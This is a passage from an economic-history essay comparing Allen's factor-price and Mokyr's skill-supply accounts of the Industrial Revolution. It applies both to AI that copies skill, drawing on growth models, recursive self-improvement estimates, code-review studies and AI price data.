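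The landowners apparently would have preferred to go on as before, since they tried hard to keep their workers and the flooded land did not become more valuable as they bought equipment. Tractors had been available well before the 1930s, but landowners in the South hardly used them while labour was cheap. This resembles Allen's account of French spinners and the jenny, although the southern landowners kept labour cheap partly by force.

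The US government caused the second shortage in 1964 by ending the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican workers to American farms. It excluded almost half a million workers in the hope of raising pay for American farmhands. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had depended heavily on these workers with states that had not. They could not detect any effect on wages or employment. Farmers had switched to methods that needed less labour, and to different crops.

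A real shortage of workers can leave wages unchanged, as it did on American farms in the 1960s, where farmers could change to methods that already existed. Merchants in the 1750s had no machine to buy, so a shortage of hand spinners should have raised the piece rate unless employers were holding it down. The American case therefore does little to help a defender of Allen explain why Humphries and Schneider found no steady rise in spinners' piece rates before the jenny.

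### Invention or only adoption

Both American studies are about adoption. The study by Voth and colleagues is mainly about adoption too, because Meikle invented his thresher before the wars.

Most of the evidence that labour shortages led to invention comes from later periods. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, found more labour-saving patents in countries and regions with lower birth rates. They also used deaths in the Second World War to argue that a shortage of young workers matters more than a smaller population. One nineteenth-century case is the French cholera epidemics of 1832, 1849 and 1854, which Franck studied in *Labor scarcity, technology adoption and innovation*. Where more people died, farmers adopted more new technology and there was more innovation in agriculture, but manufacturers adopted less.

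| Study | What became scarce | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Voth and colleagues | Farm workers in England and Wales, 1793–1815 | Adoption, and some later improvement |
| Hanlon | American cotton in Britain, 1861–65 | Invention |
| Hornbeck and Naidu | Cheap farm labour on the Mississippi after 1927 | Adoption |
| Clemens and colleagues | Mexican farm workers in the United States after 1964 | Adoption |
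| Franck | Workers in France after cholera | Adoption and invention in farming, adoption in industry |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Young workers in many countries | Invention |

None of these researchers measured how expensive labour affected the invention of machines in eighteenth-century Britain, which is the main subject of Allen's account.

### No matching test for mechanics

None of these studies includes a sudden change in the supply of mechanics either. Voth and his co-authors know where mechanics had trained, but no event in their study suddenly added or removed any. The watchmakers' fees and medieval watermills that Mokyr and his co-authors used reflect long-standing differences between places.

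Sudden shortages of ordinary labour are much easier to find than sudden changes in the supply of mechanics. A war, an epidemic or a new law can remove hundreds of thousands of workers within a few years, and officials usually count them. Mechanics were a small group whose skills took years to learn, so their numbers changed slowly. When many of them did arrive somewhere at once, it was often because an employer who already wanted machines had sent for them, as the French did with Lancashire textile workers.

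The factor-price account has therefore been tested better than the skilled-mechanics account. Economists have shown fairly convincingly that labour shortages can make people adopt machines. The evidence for mechanics is still mostly about which places had them, though this does not mean that mechanics mattered less.

Historians could try a fairer comparison with records they already have. They know that 43 per cent of army recruits were day labourers, so at least some army records give men's trades. If enough of the other recruits were smiths and wheelwrights, historians could compare districts that lost mechanics with districts that lost labourers. If the skill-supply account is right, farmers in the districts that lost mechanics should have adopted fewer machines. Parliament's decision in 1824 to let skilled workers emigrate might also test this, if foreign employers recruited much more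 heavily in some towns than in others.

### What the wartime evidence means for Allen's account

Caprettini suggests that wartime shortages may help explain why Britain industrialized first. He notes that Britain was at war in about one year out of three during the eighteenth century, and that its forces were about three times as large, relative to population, as Napoleon's Grande Armée. This may be right for threshing, which was men's work, but it is a poor explanation for the spinning machines, because the army and navy took men and most spinners were women. Recruitment left more women per man in the districts it affected most.

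The study does support part of Allen's account. It shows that British employers replaced workers with machines when labour became scarce, and its evidence comes from outside the few industries on which he mostly relies. The adoption of threshing machines counts against the view that the cost of labour had little to do with mechanization.

The English evidence does not show that labour costs explain the difference between Britain and France. English farmers in 1800 could buy a machine that had already been invented, and many had a smith or wheelwright nearby who could mend it. With skill in good supply, it is natural that labour costs determined who adopted the machine. If French employers lacked mechanics, higher wages might have done little to encourage them to mechanize, just as heavy recruitment had no clear effect in the parts of England and Wales with fewer than two trained apprentices.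 This comparison probably understates the difficulty for a French employer, because an English farmer with no mechanic in his own district could send for one from the next.

The French cholera results leave the question open. French farmers turned to new technology when workers died, so labour shortages could have this effect outside Britain. But in industry, where Allen's argument matters most, labour shortages reduced the adoption of new technology. By 1832 French manufacturers could import British methods and hire British mechanics, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to what higher wages would have done in France in 1760.

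## What each account implies if skill can be copied at once

AI might do something like multiply a country's mechanics overnight, which apprenticeship could never have done. Suppose a computer system can do the work of a good engineer or mechanic, and its owner can run as many copies as he has computing power for. The thousandth engineer then costs no more than the second and starts work on the same day.

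Neither Allen nor Mokyr seems to have worked through this case, so the predictions below are inferences from their theories. They use the earlier condition that the users' combined gain must exceed the development cost, counting only the first year's gains. They also use the same hypothetical machine, which saves each of 1,000 users 100 days' work a year, costs each user 400 pence a year and costs 240,000 pence to develop.

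### If only development gets cheaper

Suppose that copying cuts the development cost to a tenth, 24,000 pence, and changes nothing else.

| Daily wage | Gain for all users | Worth developing at 240,000 pence? | Worth developing at 24,000 pence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pence | 400,000 pence | Yes | Yes |
| 5 pence | 100,000 pence | No | Yes |
| 4 pence | nil | No | No |

If skill was the scarce input, many machines were like the one at 5 pence, and progress would speed up as soon as copying began. If prices were the obstacle, most undeveloped machines were like the one at 4 pence, so copies of the best engineers could design them for almost nothing and still find no customers.

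Cheaper development lowers the wage at which the machine becomes profitable from 6.4 pence to just over 4.2, and even free development would lower it only to 4. Cheaper development has a larger effect on the number of users an inventor needs. At a wage of 5 pence, that number falls from more than 2,400 to 240, so tools for one small trade or region could become worth developing.

Extra mechanics would have helped Boulton and Watt's waiting customers at once, but a hundred more English engineers would have made little difference to the ironworks in Burgundy while coal there was so expensive.

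The jenny fits neither case well. It was cheap to develop, and by Crafts's calculation it would have been profitable in England for a century before Hargreaves built it. Perhaps nobody had thought of it, and the condition assumes that someone already has the idea. In Chicago Booth Review's *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI*, Mokyr says that much innovation recombines existing ideas, and that people can only recombine what they know about. Crompton's mule was one such recombination. Copies could help find new ideas by trying many more combinations than people have time for.

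### If copying also changes the machine

Copied skill could also make the machine cheaper to own. If it halved the yearly cost to 200 pence, each user would gain 200 pence a year even at a wage of 4 pence. The total gain of 200,000 pence a year would be less than the old development cost but more than eight times the new one, so a machine that had not seemed worth developing at that wage would now be well worth it.

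Copying skill can lower only the part of the machine's cost that pays for skilled work. If that part is half of the 400 pence, and the rest pays for timber, iron, fuel and interest, the cost cannot fall below 200 pence, and the machine will lose money at any wage below 2 pence.

By Allen's figures, the jenny would have been profitable in France at its English price. If it cost more in France because skilled work cost more there, copying the skill would have made it profitable without any change in French wages. In Burgundy, copies of skilled workers would have had to find a way to smelt iron with much less coal.

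Engineers took more than a century to make a similar saving in the steam engine, and copies of skilled engineers might have made it sooner. But if learning is as local as Paul David supposed, a thousand extra engineers would learn little about an engine that nobody nearby had bought.

The condition also leaves out new products. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian, said in a World Economic Forum (2026) interview that if people had done nothing but automate since 1800, they would have productive farms and cheap textiles but no aeroplanes, vaccines or computers. Copied skill could produce new goods even where labour was too cheap to be worth saving. So even if Allen is entirely right about spinning machines, copying skill could still change a great deal.

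### AI as a labour-saving machine

An AI system that does an engineer's work is a labour-saving machine, so whether a firm gains from using it depends on what the firm pays its engineers. Suppose doing an engineer's daily work with AI costs £150 in computing power and checking. A firm that pays its engineers £400 a day would gain £250 by switching, while a firm that pays £100 would lose £50. AI should therefore spread first where skilled people are expensive, much as threshing machines spread where the navy had drawn workers away from farms.

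The productivity objection to Allen applies here too. If an engineer paid £400 does four times as much work as one paid £100, both firms pay the same per unit of work and have the same reason to switch.

In *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), the Stanford growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti build a related assumption into their model: the tasks firms automate next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. They treat this as equivalent to choosing the tasks at which people are least productive. The assumption is about unit labour cost rather than the wage alone, so it avoids the objection that Kelly and colleagues raise against Allen.

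AI may also push wages down once firms use it, which would weaken the incentive to save labour. If people who lost their jobs to AI looked for other work and drove the daily wage in the example from 8 pence to 5, the machine's users would gain 100,000 pence instead of 400,000. The machine would still be worth inventing because development would be cheap. At 4 pence it would not be, so by lowering wages, copying skill could partly offset the encouragement it gives to invention.

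Handloom weavers went through something similar. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) recounts that they benefited when spinning machines made yarn cheaper, but that their wages and working conditions deteriorated when factory looms took over. After watching this happen, the economist David Ricardo abandoned his belief that machines were bound to benefit workers. IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) describes Manchester weavers who worked 18 hours a day to survive as their wages collapsed. Every fall in their pay reduced what a manufacturer saved by buying a power loom, which may have kept some handlooms in use longer.

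However, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that automation can raise wages if it comes with new tasks for people, or if industries that complement the machines hire enough extra workers. If AI designed machines faster than people could build them, fitters and electricians would become more valuable, and firms would have a stronger reason to automate their work too.

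Low wages might do little to discourage investment in machines if machines could do almost everything. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects published growth scenarios, including one in which capital can replace labour completely, wages collapse, and output then grows by 18 per cent a year. In such an economy, investors would build machines for what they produce, almost regardless of how much human labour they saved.

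### Skill without hands

Copying Watt's mind a thousand times in 1768 would not have fixed his badly fitting cylinder unless one of the copies had designed a better boring machine and found somebody to build it.

The skill that Mokyr and his co-authors describe was mostly in the hand and eye, learned from a master. In the podcast interview *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026), Mokyr said that Britain trained its mechanics better because apprentices could choose their masters, and the masters had to compete for them. An AI system that could only reason would take over part of the inventor's work and perhaps some of the tweaker's, but little of the implementer's.

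The effect on the example is large. Suppose design and calculation account for 60,000 pence of the development cost, and workmanship, materials and trials account for 180,000.

| What copying achieves | Development cost | Lowest wage at which the machine pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 240,000 pence | 6.4 pence |
| Free design | 180,000 pence | 5.8 pence |
| Free design, and half as much building and testing | 90,000 pence | 4.9 pence |
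| Everything at a tenth of the cost | 24,000 pence | 4.2 pence |

If only the design work is free, the machine is still not worth developing at a wage of 5 pence. The skill-supply account would then predict only a modest gain from AI, because the scarce skill was mostly in the workshop. It seems possible that the copies could reason well enough to halve the building and testing, and the machine would then be worth developing at 5 pence. With better analysis, Wyatt and Paul might have learned sooner what was wrong with their rollers. But if a furnace has to burn for several days, each trial takes that long however many engineers there are, and running more trials at once requires building more furnaces.

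This limit was probably tighter in the eighteenth century than it is now. Engineers can now test many designs by simulation, and computer-controlled tools can cut metal from a digital file, so less of the work depends on a craftsman's hands. An AI system could also reduce the skill each worker needs by guiding an inexperienced fitter through a job, much as Boulton and Watt reduced it by assigning narrow tasks. I doubt instructions would have been enough for a puddler judging molten iron, but a lot of modern manufacturing is easier to describe.

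*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the argument about physical work into a growth model. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as handling objects. In the model, a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task does too, or when an extra unit of it becomes worth more and more. The model assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. If computing power is finite, people may keep these jobs because automating them costs too much. If computing power is unlimited, people keep them only if at least one essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of it. That is a very strong condition, and whether it holds depends on what robots can do, which can't be determined from the model.

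*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects AI to overcome the limit by speeding up research, which would improve robots until they could drive a self-sustaining expansion of industry. Humanoid robots would be in demand first because most existing equipment suits human workers. But people would have to help build the first capable robots, so the expansion would start fairly gradually. If this is right, a shortage of mechanics would at first limit what copied reasoning could achieve, but copied reasoning would later help to end that shortage.

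### What growth economists assume is scarce

The best-known arguments for a takeoff concern labour in general, rather than mechanics. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year. His summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), notes that the world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900 and doubled every 20 to 30 years. At 30 per cent a year, it would double every two or three years.

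Davidson argues that for most of the past 10,000 years, more output supported more people, who produced more goods and ideas. This feedback loop ended when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because the owners of AI systems can spend extra output on more copies of them.

If production follows the Cobb-Douglas form and capital earns a quarter of all income, roughly the share *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives, doubling the machines alone raises output by only about 19 per cent. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output. If the additional workers also improve technology, output more than doubles, and the economy can expand even more next time.

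Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reach a similar conclusion after considering nine counterarguments. They think AI that could broadly replace human labour might plausibly make growth ten times faster, but that nobody should be very confident that it will. Regulation might slow AI down, and land, energy and capital might be hard to expand quickly. Allen emphasizes energy, and high fuel costs could limit an economy of AI workers much as they limited coke smelting in France.

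Other economists expect the work that AI can't do to hold growth back. As some things get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever remains slow and expensive to produce, which economists call cost disease. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in an earlier paper, "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", where the inputs that stay scarce are essential tasks that are hard to improve.

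Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody using one is 100 million times more productive.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that skilled technical work makes up a tenth of all costs, that AI multiplies it by x, and that the supply of everything else stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between technical work and everything else is 0.5, output compared with its starting level is

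output = 1 / (0.1/x + 0.9)

Suppose technical work initially earns 10 per cent of income. If the elasticity of substitution between technical work and other inputs is 0.5, ten times as much technical work raises output by about 10 per cent, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 11 per cent. If the elasticity is 1, as in the Cobb-Douglas form, ten times as much technical work raises output by 26 per cent, a thousand times as much doubles it, and there is no upper limit. The effect of copying skill can therefore be small or large depending on an elasticity that nobody knows very precisely.

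The same calculation would have made British mechanics look unimportant. The most skilled workers were only 3 to 5 per cent of the labour force, so their pay cannot have been a large part of the economy's costs. But other people received much of the benefit of their work, as when Crompton left the mule unpatented. What firms pay for technical skill may therefore be a poor measure of what additional skill would contribute through invention. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by modelling the production of ideas as well as goods, although they assume that research has weak links too.

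Jones and Tonetti's study of American data supports part of this picture. They find that about half of past growth came from automation, according to a summary by Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). In the March draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), they estimate that capital's productivity at a given task grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Hand spinning fits this well, since the wheel had changed little while the jenny improved quickly.

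Their forecasts vary widely with the assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reads their paper as predicting that output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) notes that in their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. The blog's author expects at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. Because its results differ so much, the model is more useful for showing what growth depends on than for predicting it.

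Two other models add inputs similar to those in the debate about eighteenth-century Britain. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that growth stays finite if only data or only capital accumulates, but has no limit if both do. Data play a role like that of experience in David's theory. In *GATE* (2025), unautomated tasks can hold back automated ones, and some inputs are in fixed supply. *GATE* uses a single constant for how well AI and people can replace each other, and acknowledges that the real pattern is probably more complicated.

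| Work | Scarce input |
|---|---|
| Davidson | Workers and researchers, whose numbers no longer rise with output |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Workers at first, then possibly land, energy and capital |
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks that machines cannot yet do well |
| *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* | Physical work |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | People to build the first capable robots |
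| *Data-Driven Automation* | Data and capital, each of which needs the other |
| *GATE* | Unautomated tasks and inputs in fixed supply |

Most of these models are closer to Mokyr than to Allen, because they focus on how much work people and machines can do. Allen's concerns appear mainly in the supply of energy and the order in which firms automate tasks. In his account, a firm pays for a machine only if it expects to gain from it, so even an enormous supply of engineering might go unused where the other inputs were too expensive.

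### What economic historians have said about AI

Allen does not seem to have published a view on AI, though he was still discussing why Britain came first in On Humans' *Why Did the Industrial Revolution Happen in Britain?* (2026). Other writers draw on his finding that British wages stagnated while output per worker rose, and caught up only after the mid-nineteenth century. The IMF article concludes from this that new technology may do little for workers until it creates new tasks for them. This conclusion addresses who gains from AI, but not whether high wages would lead to more invention.

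Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, has said much more. His prize lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), called AI a "fabulous RA", or research assistant. He divides useful knowledge into knowing what is true of nature and knowing how to make things, and thinks each adds to the other. His example in Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025) is the steam engine. Early science helped engineers build it, physicists worked out thermodynamics by studying it, and Rudolf Diesel then used thermodynamics to design a better engine. Mokyr thinks this process could continue indefinitely.

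Mokyr also compares AI with the telescope and the microscope. In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr* (2025), he points out that artisans built those instruments before scientists made discoveries with them. In this comparison, AI helps scientists learn more, as the instruments did, but doesn't do the artisans' work. By Mokyr's account of Britain, new knowledge is of limited use until somebody can build and maintain what it makes possible. His history is therefore a reason to be more cautious about the speed of a takeoff than his praise for AI as a research tool might suggest.

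Mokyr is cautious for other reasons. He told Aventine that predicting the effects of AI now would be like asking Newcomen how his engine would change the world. He also said he does not expect AI to create abundance. In the Chicago Booth interview, he calls current investment in AI something of a speculative bubble. He worries most that governments and other institutions will adapt too slowly or misuse the technology.

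On labour, Mokyr sounds like Allen. He expects ageing populations to leave the world short of workers rather than jobs, and Forbes Hrvatska's *Nobelovci* reports him saying that machines run by AI will do work that nobody is available or willing to do. Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026) quotes the published version of his Nobel lecture, in which he hopes that ageing and climate change will act as "focusing devices" and speed up technological change. He says this depends on advancing science and on institutions that respond in time, so the supply of knowledge still matters to him. But if a shortage of workers can speed up invention now, it could also have done so in the eighteenth century, which is more than he and Meisenzahl conceded in 2011.

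## Measurements of AI in 2025 and 2026: is skill or another input scarce?

Programmers were among the first skilled workers whose work AI could copy on a large scale, so software offers an early test of these predictions. If companies were short of programmers, they should now be finishing far more software. If they were short of something else, much of the extra code should pile up or go unused. AI companies are especially interesting because the software they write includes the next generation of AI.

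### AI research done by AI

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing 80 per cent of the company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review then became the constraint there.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect other figures from AI companies. Anthropic's engineers estimated in spring 2026 that Claude had made them four times as productive. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by its models and by people, Mythos Preview did better than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

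These companies have an interest in making their models look useful, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. The figures also measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster AI improves as a result.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress could keep accelerating even if AI companies stopped adding staff and computing power. Their condition, in simplified form, is

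return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 per cent more effort seems to raise efficiency by about 1 per cent. Ability here is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. A 15 per cent gain in efficiency adds about one point to that score.

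Suppose a model one point better raises research effort by 15 per cent. The extra effort raises efficiency by 15 per cent, which adds another point. If the effect on research effort were larger than 15 per cent, each round of improvement would be bigger than the last, and if it were smaller, the rounds would shrink toward zero.

The index rose by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. If research productivity rose fourfold over the same period, each point raised it by about 9 per cent. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over those 16 points.

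That margin is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. If that is right and research effort only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster, which would raise the threshold, and the true gain in productivity is probably less than fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect of each extra point has been increasing.

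Taken at face value, the calculation suggests that AI companies lacked more than skill, since copying a lot of it has not yet been enough to sustain an acceleration. But it can't show what else they lack, because the rounds would also die away if the remaining ideas were harder to find.

Watching the pace of progress would not settle this either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same feedback and concludes that it can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback.

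*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites growth in AI companies' staff of roughly 140 per cent a year since ChatGPT appeared. People therefore still seem to be worth employing alongside copies of AI models, which fits the skill-supply account, although the figure includes all employees, such as salespeople.

### More code, but few more releases

Developers save their changes to software in bundles called commits. They then submit a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. From time to time they publish a finished version, called a release, for people to use.

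In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI at each stage, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, because many developers working at the same time as the adopters were using AI privately, which would have made them a misleading comparison.

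The tools came in three generations: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a whole task alone. For a developer who had adopted all three, output changed as follows:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
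| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the human work that remains at each stage, especially reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so extra code is a very poor replacement for a reviewer's time. In the earlier example, where technical work made up a tenth of all costs, this elasticity would reduce the most that technical work could add to output from 11 per cent to less than 4. Even if technical work made up half of all costs, the limit would be 26 per cent.

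Reviewing code takes skill, so these results are compatible with the skill-supply account, in which the ability to judge code became scarce as code became abundant. But Demirer and colleagues infer the bottleneck from how the effect shrinks. The same pattern would appear if reviewers were plentiful but developers had no reason to publish new versions more often.

They also counted new apps in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Releases of new apps have increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. This looks more like the lack of users in Allen's account. However, the new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover good ones, and the data cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The study also leaves out software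 that companies write for their own use, where some of the gains may be.

### Code review at one company

A single firm's records can show where work is delayed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' output within a year, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure.

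The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's pull requests before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of this increase was company-wide and may have had nothing to do with AI. After adjusting for that part, He and colleagues attribute a 46 per cent rise to AI, but this estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

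Developers' output gain from AI grew from about 12 per cent when they first adopted it to about twice that after nine months. This resembles Paul David's local learning, but the AI models were also improving, and the study could not separate the two effects. The estimated gain was 44 per cent in newer code but only 12 per cent in code from before 2022, where the true gain could have been zero.

The total number of pull requests more than tripled, because the company also had more developers writing them, but the number of reviewers grew only by half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. The company responded mainly by automating:

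| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to completion than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

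As with Boulton and Watt's late engines, the demand was already there and a shortage of skilled people was holding up the work. But the company found a way around the shortage within months, and developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards. Human review was only a temporary limit if the automated reviewers were good enough, but if they missed faults that will be expensive to repair, the company only postponed the cost. The study did not measure defects or failures directly.

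Public code shows a similar but less clear shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organizations on GitHub. Humans reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for those with such signs was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few very active people may account for it. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

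The company in He's study set no limit on spending. Its monthly bill for Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The price of AI did not hold the company back, but it could still matter to a firm with less money or cheaper programmers.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Providers charge for AI by the token, a word or part of a word. Estimates of how fast the price is falling differ enormously:

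| Estimate | What it follows | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and others | Price of reaching a fixed benchmark score | 80 to 90% |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of completing tasks at a fixed level of performance | About 92% |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | List price per token at a given level of ability | About 40% |
| Zhu, same models | List price per token of each model while it stays on sale | About 7% |

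*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. After accounting for cheaper hardware and competition between providers, it attributes about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with a single scale of ability built from thousands of benchmark scores. Providers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. They release a better one at a similar price, so an index that follows individual models misses most of the improvement. Zhu's index, which adjusts for ability, fell between January 2025 and July 2026, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 59 per cent a year. Half of the total fall came in two months of 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

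The estimates differ partly because most earlier studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score, while Zhu's index averages prices across the whole market. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data became only 37 to 57 per cent cheaper a year, depending on the capability required. The studies also cover different periods and levels of performance.

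A price per token is a poor guide to the cost of finished work, because one model may need many more tokens than another. Zhu at first reported a result for the cost per completed task, but withdrew it in the latest version. The token counts came from a single set of measurements in summer 2026, and none of the estimates could show whether the cost had fallen or risen. Zhu's data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on which Emberson and Roodman based their estimate of a thirteenfold yearly fall, so they can neither confirm nor refute that estimate.

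In the invented example, AI did an engineer's daily work for £150, so a firm that paid its engineers £100 had no reason to use it. If the whole £150 went on computing, and computing prices fell by 40 per cent a year, AI would cost £90 after a year and the firm would switch. After a fivefold fall it would cost £30. But if £100 of the original cost paid people to check the work, no fall in computing prices would make AI cheaper than the engineers. A shortage of reviewers can therefore keep AI unprofitable where wages are low, which makes it hard to separate Allen's account, based on factor prices, from the one based on skill.

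Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running frontier models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer models are larger and reason more before they answer. Last year's level of skill is getting cheaper, but the newest level still takes a lot of computing power. Neither trend shows what is scarce, because a price can fall when supply grows or when few people want to buy.

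### Computing power, electricity and data centres

Copied AI researchers need computers to run on and more computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other development work. By another estimate, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models.

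Many improvements in AI also work better in large models than in small ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports an estimate that efficiency improved 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and all other improvements contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If this is right, companies with the same ideas but no growth in computing power would have gained very little from them.

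This is the best evidence here that something other than skill limits AI research. However, the same paper notes that the estimate is much lower than others. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed for a fixed result has halved about every nine months. Somebody also still has to think of the ideas that depend on scale. To find out which input matters more, researchers would need to know how easily AI companies can replace computing power with labour. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

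The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so computing power may limit how fast AI improves without stopping it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought shortages of energy and chips were unlikely to slow progress, because it saw no sign of a slowdown. The lack of a slowdown so far does not rule out a shortage later.

Electricity seems too cheap to decide whether an individual firm uses AI. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that each output token takes 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours, or at most 2 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. At an illustrative 20 pence per kilowatt-hour, an engineer's £400 daily wage would buy the electricity for at least a billion tokens. The cost of coal mattered much more to the owner of a Newcomen engine.

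The total supply of electricity could still limit how many copies can run. *Photons = Tokens* argues that energy use rises as tokens get cheaper, because people use many more of them, and compares this with the effect of Watt's more efficient engine. The company in He's study fits this pattern on a small scale, since its spending on Claude Code per developer rose twentyfold in nine months. But the company was still adopting the tool, and total demand may not keep growing that fast.

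Local opposition has also limited the supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition caused the collapse of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. Neither more engineers nor a higher wage would have got those projects built. This fits Allen's account better than the skill-supply account, but the obstacle was a lack of political consent rather than a price.

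The software studies can't show whether physical work will become the main limit, because code doesn't have to be manufactured once it is written. Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced use of AI and that their estimates may not apply elsewhere.

### Whether expensive labour attracts AI

The evidence on whether AI spreads first where wages are high is mostly about countries. Anthropic compared the use of Claude in September 2025 with each country's working-age population:

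| Country | Use compared with its share of population |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.6 times |
| Canada | 2.9 times |
| Indonesia | 0.36 times |
| India | 0.27 times |
| Nigeria | 0.2 times |

Use rises strongly with income, as the factor-price account predicts. But richer countries also have better internet, more office work and more people who know how to use AI, so the skill-supply account predicts a similar ranking. Higher wages may again reflect higher productivity. These figures also describe use of Claude's consumer app, while Allen's account is about employers.

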